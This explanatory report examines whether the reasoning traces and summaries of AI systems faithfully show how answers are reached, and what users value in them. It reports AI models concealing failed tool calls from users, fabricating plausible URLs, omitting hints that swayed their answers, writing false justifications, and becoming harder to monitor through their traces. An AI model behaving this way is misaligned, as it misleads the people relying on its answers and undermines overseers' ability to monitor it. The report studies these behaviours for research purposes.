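# Whether users value transparent AI reasoning over plausible-sounding answers

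## What AI systems show of their reasoning and what it means to value it

Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Many of these systems now write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. A model trained to do this is called a reasoning model, and researchers call the steps its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Writing out the steps often improves the answer. Companies also show users the steps, or some version of them, and users may read them as an account of where the answer came from. Whether users want that account to be honest when honesty makes the system look unsure or mistaken depends partly on what they are shown and partly on what "want" means.

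Suppose a tenant uploads her lease as a PDF and asks how much notice she must give before moving out. The tool that reads PDFs fails, but the model answers anyway. The tenant might see any of four things.

| Display form | What the tenant reads |
|---|---|
| Answer only | You must give 60 days' written notice. |
| Raw reasoning trace, with the answer | The user wants the notice period in the attached lease. The PDF reader returned an error. Retry: same error. I can't see the lease. Most leases say 30 or 60 days, and 60 is the safer guess. Answer 60. |
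| Reasoning summary, with the answer | Looked for the notice period, considered common lease terms and settled on 60 days. |
| Post-hoc explanation, with the answer | Sixty days is usual for a lease like yours, because it gives the landlord time to find a new tenant. |

The answer is the same each time, and only the raw trace shows that no person or AI system has read the lease. A reasoning summary is a shortened, tidied version of the trace. A careful summary would have kept the error, but this one left out the one line the tenant needed. A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer has been fixed, so it can be fluent and sensible yet have no connection to how the system reached the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used these four forms as experimental conditions because they cover most of what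 people see when using such systems. A fifth condition gave arguments for and against the answer.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, which are models that operate software tools on a user's behalf, by disabling their file-reading tools and then asking questions about an attached file. Across 11 models, the agents' final reports did not mention that they had been unable to read the file in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. Some logs contained a line such as "Dose found: None", yet the answer that followed gave a definite dose. The questions were partly responsible, because many demanded a set format, such as a choice among options, which left little room to say "I could not open the file". When the researchers dropped that demand for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell by 22.5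 to 40 percentage points.

Newer models can do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar test, in which the task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions it adds in its products to prevent such omissions, so the results reflect the models' baseline behaviour.

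### From trace to answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through layers of mathematical operations to produce the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, explains that a reasoning model first writes text to a scratch pad, then passes that text back through the layers to produce further steps until it reaches an answer. Early steps in this written trace can therefore shape later ones, so the trace is some evidence of how the model reached its answer. However, the process doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the trace or repeats what is in it.

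The trace is otherwise ordinary text. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that the model emits a special marker before its scratch work and another before its answer, and software sends the text after each marker to a different place. *ReTrace* (2025), a tool for visualising traces, sorts the text that the model DeepSeek-R1 generates into phases. The model restates the problem and makes a first attempt. It then often reviews that attempt or tries another approach, with openings such as "Alternatively", before it prepares the final answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, so a real trace can be much longer than the few lines in the tenant's example.

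Users often see a summary of a model's reasoning, written by a second model, instead of the reasoning trace itself. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, the displayed text is "never the raw chain of thought", and a different model writes the summary. OpenAI's sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" includes a plan to add "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known, but the answer only names the city. A reader cannot tell whether that plan came from the original trace or from the summariser.

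Some of a model's computation never becomes text. Even an ordinary model does a great deal of arithmetic between one token and the next. Kahn reports that part of GPT-6 Astra goes further by using a looped Transformer, in which a block of layers feeds its output directly back into itself several times without writing anything to the scratch pad. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique so that the reasoning stays legible.

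The final answer can omit what the trace contains. Futurism described a case that OpenAI published in 2024 about its early reasoning model o1-preview. After a long conversation about brownie recipes, a user asked for more references. The trace included the reminder that "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones", and the user received fake links with no warning. The gap also appears in other models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in exam questions and found, by a rough keyword count across 12 models, that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers.

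### Faithful, plausible and verifiable

Faithfulness is the extent to which a model's displayed reasoning reflects what actually led it to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, illustrates this with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm, which makes the third side 13 cm and the perimeter 30 cm. If the question includes a false hint that the three sides sum to 32, and the model copies 32 but presents it as the result of its own addition, the displayed reasoning is unfaithful because it omits the hint that decided the answer.

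Nobody can directly observe what led a model to an answer, so researchers test the faithfulness of its reasoning indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness of reasoning from faithfulness to the input, which means that the output sticks to what the user supplied. A summary of a news article can be faithful to the article without revealing how the model wrote it.

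Plausibility is how convincing an answer or explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true. The remark about giving the landlord time to find a new tenant would be just as plausible if the lease required 90 days. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), which drew this distinction for language models, argues that their training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. It gives the example of a doctor who accepts a convincing but unfaithful explanation without checking it and gives the patient the wrong treatment.

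Verifiability is how well a reader can tell from what is shown whether an answer is right. In an example from Anthropic, a model finds the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. The displayed text has three lines of division with remainders and ends at 21, and anyone with a calculator can confirm each line. That text is a summary and may not match the original trace, but the reader can still check the answer. A quotation of the notice clause with its page number would likewise let the tenant check the answer. People check only when checking takes little enough effort, according to earlier research on explanations cited in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026).

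A faithful trace does not guarantee a correct answer. The tenant's raw trace is faithful if the guess in it really did produce the answer. If the lease requires 90 days, that answer is wrong, but the trace is still useful because seeing the guess gives her a reason to check the lease. If the lease requires 60 days, the answer is right by luck. Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly and require the reasoning to be sound as well. On their definition, an accurate record of bad reasoning is unfaithful, as is a display that conceals steps, even though a user can correct a bad step only if she can see it.

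Unfaithful reasoning can also end in a correct answer. Barez and colleagues describe one pattern in which a trace gives the third side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13. A few lines later the trace uses 13, with no mention of a correction, and the perimeter comes out right. The correction happened outside the text. They also cite work on the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which solves 36 + 59 partly by a kind of table lookup for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". An explanation that showed only the schoolbook method of carrying the one would reach the correct answer, 95, but would poorly describe what the model did.

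Orderly reasoning does not guarantee a correct answer either. *TRACE* (2026), a method for scoring how well a trace is built as an argument, gave a high score of 0.86 to a chemistry trace that ended in the wrong option, and low scores to some traces that were full of hesitation but ended in the right one. Sometimes the steps do not lead to the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces with wrong answers from a counting test, and in 434 of them the number returned could not be worked out from the visible reasoning. In some of those traces, the model described a count without doing one, and in others it endorsed a number that had appeared before any counting began.

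### Five senses of "value"

A company or researcher may base the claim that users value transparent reasoning on very different kinds of evidence. One kind is what people say they want. The tenant might well say in a survey that an AI should tell her when it cannot open a file. Another kind is how people judge actual answers, either by rating one of two higher or by pressing a thumbs-up button.

A third sense is reliance, which means acting on an AI's answer, as distinct from saying one trusts it. The tenant relies on the 60 days when she posts her notice and books the removal van. A fourth sense is commercial, meaning which product she pays for or opens again next month. The fifth is what helps her decide well, which here means giving the notice the lease requires. Judging that requires knowing what the lease says, which can't be inferred from her satisfaction or loyalty.

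Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, belongs with the fifth sense. If a system marks a hundred answers "70% sure", about seventy of them should be correct. Good calibration helps the tenant decide when to rely on the answer and when to read the lease herself, which she can't judge from a flat "60 days". Readers can be poorly calibrated too, when they are more confident in an answer than the evidence on the screen justifies.

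A user may value transparency in one of these senses but not in another. The tenant may ask for candour in the survey and then mark down the candid answer because it leaves her with a lease to read. She may give the polished answer top marks and still ring the landlord before she acts. She may keep paying for a product that has misled her if she never discovers the mistake. Lim and colleagues design their experiment around this possibility, separately measuring which formats people prefer, whether they find planted errors, and how far they trust the result. Palod and colleagues likewise argue that a measure of trust means little unless we know whether the trust was warranted.

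### Users, developers and providers

Users bear the consequences of acting on an AI system's answer. They want the answer to be right, they want to spend little time on it, and they need a warning when it is based on a guess. A long raw reasoning trace may contain that warning but take more time to read than they are willing to spend.

Developers who build software, such as an advice service for tenants, on someone else's model want to see the model's reasoning trace when something goes wrong. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called OpenAI's decision to hide the trace "a big step backwards". But developers may have reasons to hide it from their own users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* warns that the trace can expose the private instructions the developer gave the model.

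The provider trains the model and sells access to it. It wants to keep its customers, spend less on computing, and avoid publishing traces that a competitor could use to train a copy. Kahn reports this last concern among American AI companies. Providers also read traces to catch misbehaving agents, so a provider can have a strong interest in honest traces but little interest in showing them to anyone else.

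## Whether displayed reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

Researchers can test faithfulness only indirectly, so they often add a hint to the question that should make no difference to the answer. They check whether the answer changes, then search the reasoning trace for any mention of the hint. Much of what researchers know about faithfulness comes from some version of this hint test.

### The hint test

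In the version Young used for *Lie to Me*, the experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer. The experimenter then asks the same question with a hint attached, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The hinted option is always wrong. If the model answered B the first time and C the second, the experimenter keeps the case, because only the hint changed between the two runs. The experimenter then checks whether the second reasoning trace mentions the professor.

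Suppose a model answers 200 questions this way. With the hint attached, it repeats its earlier answer on 110, switches to the hinted option on 75, and switches to another option on 15. If the professor appears in 30 of the traces for the 75 switches to the hinted option, the mention rate is 30/75, or 40%. The other 45 traces contain arguments for a wrong option but omit the reason the model chose it.

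The rate covers only those 75 cases, so it doesn't show how often hints change the model's answers. A model that almost never follows a hint could still have a mention rate of zero. In a few of the 75 cases, the answer may also have changed by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Young reduced this problem by setting each model to always pick the most likely next token.

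Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). By Young's account, they arranged the correct answers in the prompt's examples in a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models followed these cues and wrote explanations that never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), kept the question the same but cut the reasoning of Claude models short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, then checked whether the final answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely by task.

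In April 2025 Anthropic ran the hint test on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Some hints were more troubling than a professor's opinion, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving the answer for it to use if it chose. For hints of that kind, Claude's rate rose to 41% and R1's fell to 19%. Both models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

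Anthropic acknowledged that this experiment used quiz questions and models from only two companies, and that real tasks rarely come with a planted answer. It also noted that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing anything out first. Anthropic suggested that a model may be unable to leave out its real reasoning when it can only solve a task by writing out its steps.

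### Twelve models and six hints

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, from nine model families. Each model answered 498 questions, 300 on a broad range of academic subjects and 198 on graduate-level science. The hint about the professor was one of six. Four others were a claim that the model had picked the hinted option in an earlier conversation, a line of fake metadata containing the answer, a description of what the automatic grader expected, and the answer presented as taken from a database without authorisation. The sixth added no text but moved the hinted option to position A. It changed so few answers that Young left it out of the main analysis.

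In about a third of the runs with the five text hints, 10,276 in all, the answer changed to the planted wrong option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified each of these traces as acknowledging the hint if the reasoning depended on it. By this measure, 7,161 traces (69.7%) acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Model size explained little of this spread. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which each have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. In both families where Young could compare an older model with a newer one, the newer one scored higher, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Longer traces didn't reliably bring higher scores either. OLMo-3-7B-Think produced the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and came tenth of the twelve models. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone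 to download, produced traces a quarter as long and came second.

The kind of hint mattered more than Young had expected. Models acknowledged the unauthorised answer in 79.4% of cases and the grader's expected answer in 77.7%, but the professor in only 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. Young suggests that training may have taught models to flag rule-breaking but not to report when they defer to somebody.

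The two hints with the lowest rates are the ones that most resemble ordinary conversation. The tenant from the earlier example might mention, as background, that a friend who works in property law thinks the notice period is 30 days. If the model answers 30 days because of the friend's opinion, she needs to know that. Otherwise she will take the answer as independent confirmation of what her friend told her.

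Some evidence also suggests that models report suspicious cues more readily than useful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

### How much depends on who does the counting

DeepSeek-R1 had a mention rate of 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference. His hints were blunter and so easier to remark on, the version of R1 he used through an online service may have changed since Anthropic's study, and his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. Blunter hints and a broader definition would raise the rate even if R1 had become no more candid, so mention rates from different studies can't safely be compared.

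The count can change with the classifier, even on identical traces. Young ran a second classifier over the same 10,276 cases. It first searched each trace for telltale words, such as "professor" near "believes", and counted any match as acknowledgement. A panel of three AI judges then assessed only the traces without a match. This procedure found acknowledgement in 82.6% of cases, about 13 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

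Most of the disagreement concerns the professor and the earlier answer. For the professor, the rate was 97.3% with the word search and 53.9% with the judge. A trace might mention that a professor favours C, then work through the chemistry and arrive at C. The word search passes that trace, but the judge may well fail it because it presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer and the professor as an aside. In a companion study of the same cases, Young found that agreement between classifiers on the professor hint could be barely better than chance.

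Young writes that the ranking of the models is stable across classifiers, but his figures support this only at the extremes. Seed-1.6-Flash is last under both the judge and the word search, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is first or second. But Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh under the judge to first under the word search, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. Young also used no hand-labelled sample to check which classifier was more accurate.

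Both numbers are useful to someone reading a trace. The word search approximates how often the trace contains anything that might alert the reader, while the judge's figure is closer to how often the trace shows what the hint did.

| Model | Acknowledged, by the judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel | Hint keyword in trace | Hint keyword in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
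| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

### What the final answer leaves out

The last two columns of the table are the most relevant to ordinary users. For these, Young applied a simpler keyword count separately to the trace and to the answer that followed it. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answers. In every case counted, the model had given a wrong answer because of the hint. Someone reading only the answers could not have told them apart from answers the model had worked out for itself.

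The gap was much smaller for some models. Qwen3.5-27B kept the hint in about 80% of its answers and DeepSeek-R1 in about 73%, so reasoning models don't inherently have to leave it out of the final answer.

Young describes the gap as suppression, but a keyword count can't establish that. The prompt told each model to select exactly one option, so a short answer may omit the hint for brevity rather than to hide it. The count also misses paraphrases and includes traces that mention the professor only to dismiss him. Whatever the reason for the omission, the reader sees the same wrong option without a warning.

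A model can therefore score well on faithfulness and still leave most of its users uninformed. By the judge's count, GPT-OSS-120B had the second most faithful traces of the twelve models. Those traces help developers who log them and users who open them. A user who sees only a reasoning summary benefits if the summary keeps the line about the professor.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

A trace that omits the hint may still be accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model runs a vast number of operations in parallel, so a trace that describes them in sequential prose must leave things out, possibly including the hint.

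To test this, the researchers used three small language models and three sets of questions. They first reproduced the usual result. In every combination of model and question set, at least 80% of the answers that changed to match the hint came with a reasoning trace that didn't mention it. They then put those traces through other tests of faithfulness. One test replaces the whole trace with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the trace was contributing something. Many of the supposedly unfaithful traces passed, often more than 20% and in one setting 60%. Another test alters the model so that it loses a single step of the reasoning, then checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the traces that the researchers could test this way contained a step whose loss changed the answer.

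These results show that a trace that omits the hint can still affect the answer, but they don't show that such a trace gives the reader the right reason. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument for C, and the argument then leads it to answer C. Deleting the argument would change the answer, so the trace passes the three-dots test, yet a reader would wrongly believe that the model reached C on the merits. The same reservation applies to Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a hint can influence the answer through a trace that never mentions it.

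Their most direct test of incompleteness was to sample more traces. They reasoned that if traces omit the hint because space is short, some of the further samples should mention it. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one trace in a batch of *k* would mention the hint. With the professor hint and a batch of 16, that chance was close to 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two.

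A model could score almost 0.9 on this measure while leaving the hint out of 87% of its traces. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A user normally sees only one trace, or a summary of one.

The other two hints in the experiment were fake metadata and black squares beside the suggested option. Larger batches hardly raised the mention rate for either. By Zaman and Srivastava's reasoning, incompleteness may therefore explain many of the failures to mention the professor, but not the failures to mention these two hints. They suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, but not a formatting cue, as worth acknowledging.

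Anthropic also found that traces which omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than traces which mentioned it, which makes lack of space an unlikely explanation for the omissions. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing hinted wrong answers. In most of the scenarios, the models mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what raises cancer risk comes with a hint that points to fish. The model argues at length that fish is the culprit and never mentions the hint. A trace like this not only leaves out information but also gives the reader a reason to believe something untrue.

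In an essay that predates the Anthropic study, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a broader complaint. Because nobody knows how a model really reached its conclusion, nostalgebraist argues, researchers have settled for testing whether the answer depends on anything besides the trace, which is easier. But a trace could accurately report reasoning that the model had already completed, in which case the answer wouldn't depend on the trace. People also leave things out when they explain their decisions, and we don't usually conclude that their explanations are worthless.

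The essay is most persuasive about experiments that tamper with the trace. Suppose someone took control of your voice, made you say that everybody in France speaks Italian, and then let you name the main language of Paris yourself. If you said "French", the experimenter would mark you as unfaithful for contradicting your stated reasoning, even though you were only declining to repeat a falsehood. Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models were less faithful by this kind of measure, and they themselves suggested that larger models may be able to answer more of the questions without the trace.

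This objection doesn't apply to the hint test, because nobody edits the trace. The comparison with people is also weaker here. A surgeon recommending an operation can't list everything that shaped her judgement, and patients don't expect her to. But if she changed her recommendation after a call from the implant's manufacturer, the patient would expect to hear about the call. The hint is a similar influence, because the test counts only cases where it changed the answer.

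The dispute therefore matters more to researchers than to users. Researchers can learn a lot about how models work from a trace that is accurate but partial. But the tenant has to decide whether to trust "60 days", and a trace that doesn't mention that the PDF reader failed harms her equally whether one calls it incomplete or unfaithful.

### Whether traces need to mean anything

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the study of false trust described earlier, takes a more radical position. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that the text before an answer may improve the answer without expressing any reasoning. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a trace is honest. Training has favoured whatever text tends to precede correct answers, and that text resembles a person thinking aloud because the model learned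 from human writing.

Their main experimental support comes from *Beyond Semantics* (2025), by Stechly, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues. The researchers trained models to find routes through mazes using worked traces from a standard search algorithm, so that a program could check every step the models wrote. Models trained on entirely correct traces often reached a correct route through invalid steps. Other models were trained on irrelevant traces, taken from different mazes. They did about as well as the first group, and in some cases better.

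This shows that a trace can help a model without making sense as an argument. It doesn't show that the traces of large commercial models are meaningless, since the maze models had learned only mazes and had no language to reason in. nostalgebraist points out that ordinary language models get no such benefit from writing a row of dots before they answer, unless they are specially trained to use the dots. In a long calculation, one step can pass information to the next only through the written text, and it makes sense for a model that is good at English to use English for this.

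Monitoring is a more practical test of whether traces carry information about what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that checking traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking actions and outputs alone. But *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, describes a simulated security test in which a monitoring model missed more violations when it could also read the full trace. A trace can evidently carry information and still mislead whoever relies on it, and later experiments with human readers suggest the same.

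### Less to read in newer models

All these arguments imply that reasoning traces are most valuable on problems the model can't solve without them, and the range of such problems shrank during 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, expresses difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes.

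The cause seems to lie partly in what makes models better. Developers first train a model to predict text and measure its success by perplexity, which falls as the predictions improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity can do more without a written trace, and that some architectural changes add to the effect. Later stages of training can also increase a model's control over what its trace contains. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had reported that leading models were surprisingly poor at controlling their traces and had welcomed the result as good news for anyone reading them. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and calls on every leading developer to publish its own figures.

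The decline in monitorability has already reached products. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. AISI has found the same trend across the models it has tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as a safety problem because developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended, and so depend on being able to track what the agents do.

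When a model needs its trace to solve a problem, the written steps must contribute at least partly to the answer, but when it could have answered without them, the trace may be a post-hoc explanation, even though it appears before the answer. The explanation could still be accurate, as nostalgebraist's argument allows, but the user has lost one of the better reasons to assume so.

How far this has gone in everyday use is uncertain. A model that can solve a problem silently may not do so, and OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect stand-ins for how much a trace reveals. They may also capture only part of it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates why a model gave its answer from what steps it took to get there, either of which a reader might want from a trace. Silent mathematics bears mostly on the steps, while the hint test measures the reasons,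 and a model could get worse on one without getting worse on the other. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

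## Which kinds of displayed reasoning people like

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that 81% of US adults think a healthcare provider should tell them if it uses AI to make a diagnosis. The same share want to know if AI analyses their scans. Fewer want to know about administrative uses, but 56% still want to know when AI schedules an appointment.

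These answers concern disclosure, which requires less of a system than explanation does. A patient may be told that AI read her scan but not why it flagged a shadow on her lung. The evidence on explanations is more limited. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, which draws on surveys by a government department and two research institutes, links people's comfort with AI to safeguards such as data security, human oversight and explanations for AI-driven decisions. But survey answers don't show whether people would still welcome an explanation if it revealed that the AI had guessed.

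Experiments come closer to answering that, because participants have the reasoning in front of them when they rate it.

### Ten logic problems and three displays

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on how people respond to traces and summaries while solving problems. In it, 559 people in the US each worked on ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from an AI assistant. In one problem, they had to choose which of five sentences most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Participants had to send the assistant at least one message about each problem before giving their own answer, which could differ from the assistant's.

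One group saw only the assistant's answer. A second saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer. A third saw a reasoning summary together with the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models alone scored 5 out of 10, so a participant who copied every answer would also have scored 5.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
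| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Enjoyment, from −3 to +3 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Average time, in minutes | 43 | 51 | 59 |

Neither kind of reasoning helped people solve more problems, though the researchers had predicted that both would. The summary group solved about as many as the answer-only group and took 16 minutes longer, although some of that time went on extra rating questions. Its members trusted the assistant more and enjoyed using it more. Their enjoyment, measured by how interesting, exciting and novel they found the experience, was about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point range, while their trust was only 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale.

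Participants in every group thought they had solved about eight problems, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their scores. They also rated their confidence after each problem on a slider from 0 to 100. On average they were only 5 to 7 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The reasoning didn't widen that gap, so it didn't help people tell which of their own answers to doubt.

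Participants' comments described different ways of using the reasoning. In the full-trace group, about 35% relied mainly on the assistant for answers, and one wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% used the trace to guide them through the problem, while 21% worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning. About 10% found the trace a burden, including one who asked the assistant to "dumb it down". In the summary group, a smaller share relied mainly on the assistant for answers (27.5%), and a larger share compared its reasoning with their own (28.6%).

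Participants also rated how carefully they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI. Those who rated themselves higher overestimated their scores slightly more than the others did. The correlation was weak, at 0.18, but it is a reason to doubt that surveys can measure how carefully people read AI output.

The full-trace result is harder to interpret than the summary result because the full-trace group differed from the others in two more ways. It used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, because GPT-5, which the other groups used, provides only summaries of its reasoning. The two models scored the same on the ten problems but may have differed in style and in the kinds of mistakes they made. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped, since it gave people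 time to form their own view first. That is reasonable, but the design can't separate the effects of the trace, the model and the button on the drop from 6.18 to 5.46.

Comparing the summary group with the answer-only group avoids both issues, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had a button. This comparison supports the narrower conclusion that adding a summary made people like and trust the assistant more without helping them solve the problems.

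### When easy reading feels like understanding

Fernandes and colleagues explain their results through processing fluency, or how easily a person takes in information. In their account, people mistake this ease for evidence that they have understood the information or that it is true. The tenant can easily follow the sentence saying that 60 days gives the landlord time to find a new tenant. She may then feel that she understands her notice period, although the sentence contains nothing about her lease.

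Earlier work that the researchers cite supports parts of this account. Fluent explanations have made people feel they understood more without improving their judgement, and even explanations that contained no information have affected trust. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found a related effect with language models. It collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions. Adding a model's argument for or against an answer shifted the ratings, even though people hardly need help with such questions.

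Fernandes and colleagues tested the account on their own data with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They asked whether the displayed reasoning led people to overestimate their scores by raising their trust or their enjoyment. Only enjoyment predicted overestimation when both factors were in the model. The researchers take this as a sign that a pleasant, fluent experience matters more than a considered judgement that the AI is reliable.

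The evidence for that step is fairly weak. Trust and enjoyment were closely correlated (0.65), so their effects are hard to separate. Participants also rated their enjoyment after finishing all the problems, so some may have enjoyed the session because they thought they had done well. The effect through enjoyment is also small, roughly a seventh of one problem for the full-trace group.

The estimates in the table are a larger problem for the fluency explanation. If fluent reasoning made people think better of their own performance, the two groups that saw reasoning should have given clearly higher estimates, but all three groups gave nearly the same one. The full-trace group overestimated most because it solved fewer problems but gave about the same estimate as the others. Fluency might explain why these people didn't notice they were doing worse, but it fits the higher trust and enjoyment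 better than it fits the estimates.

It is also unclear whether a raw trace counts as fluent. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to each rate one of four kinds of reasoning about questions on the timing of events. Raw traces from DeepSeek R1 scored about 3.5 out of 5 for how well people understood the reasoning, while summaries of those traces scored 4.55 and post-hoc explanations 4.27. The raw traces also scored 4.58 out of 5 for frustration, compared with 2.04 for the summaries. The fourth kind, short and correct reasoning that a program assembled from the relevant facts, did best on nearly all the measures of clarity.

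Fernandes's participants, by contrast, enjoyed full traces as much as summaries. The two experiments used traces from different models, and people solving a problem may tolerate more text than people who only have to rate it. Fernandes's participants could also ask the assistant for a shorter version, and some did. Together, the experiments are better evidence that people like some reasoning more than none than that they generally prefer either traces or summaries.

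### The preferred format and the useful one

Readers might accept a less pleasant format if it helped them find mistakes. Lim and colleagues tested this by giving 50 people, recruited through classes at an American university, the same problems with reasoning written by GPT-5 in six formats. In the plain step-by-step format, the model works through the problem. In Plan-and-Solve, it writes a plan, then carries it out. In Least-to-Most, it breaks the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. In Buffer of Thoughts, it applies a general template taken from earlier solutions. The other two formats were a direct answer and a majority answer from several separate attempts.

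The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, so a wrong final answer couldn't make one format look worse than another. They then planted one error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the reasoning. Participants had to say which step, if any, contained an error. At the end of the session, they chose the format they found most helpful overall for evaluating AI output.

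| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Located the planted error | Saw an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 of 50 (26%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Plain step-by-step | 11 of 50 (22%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
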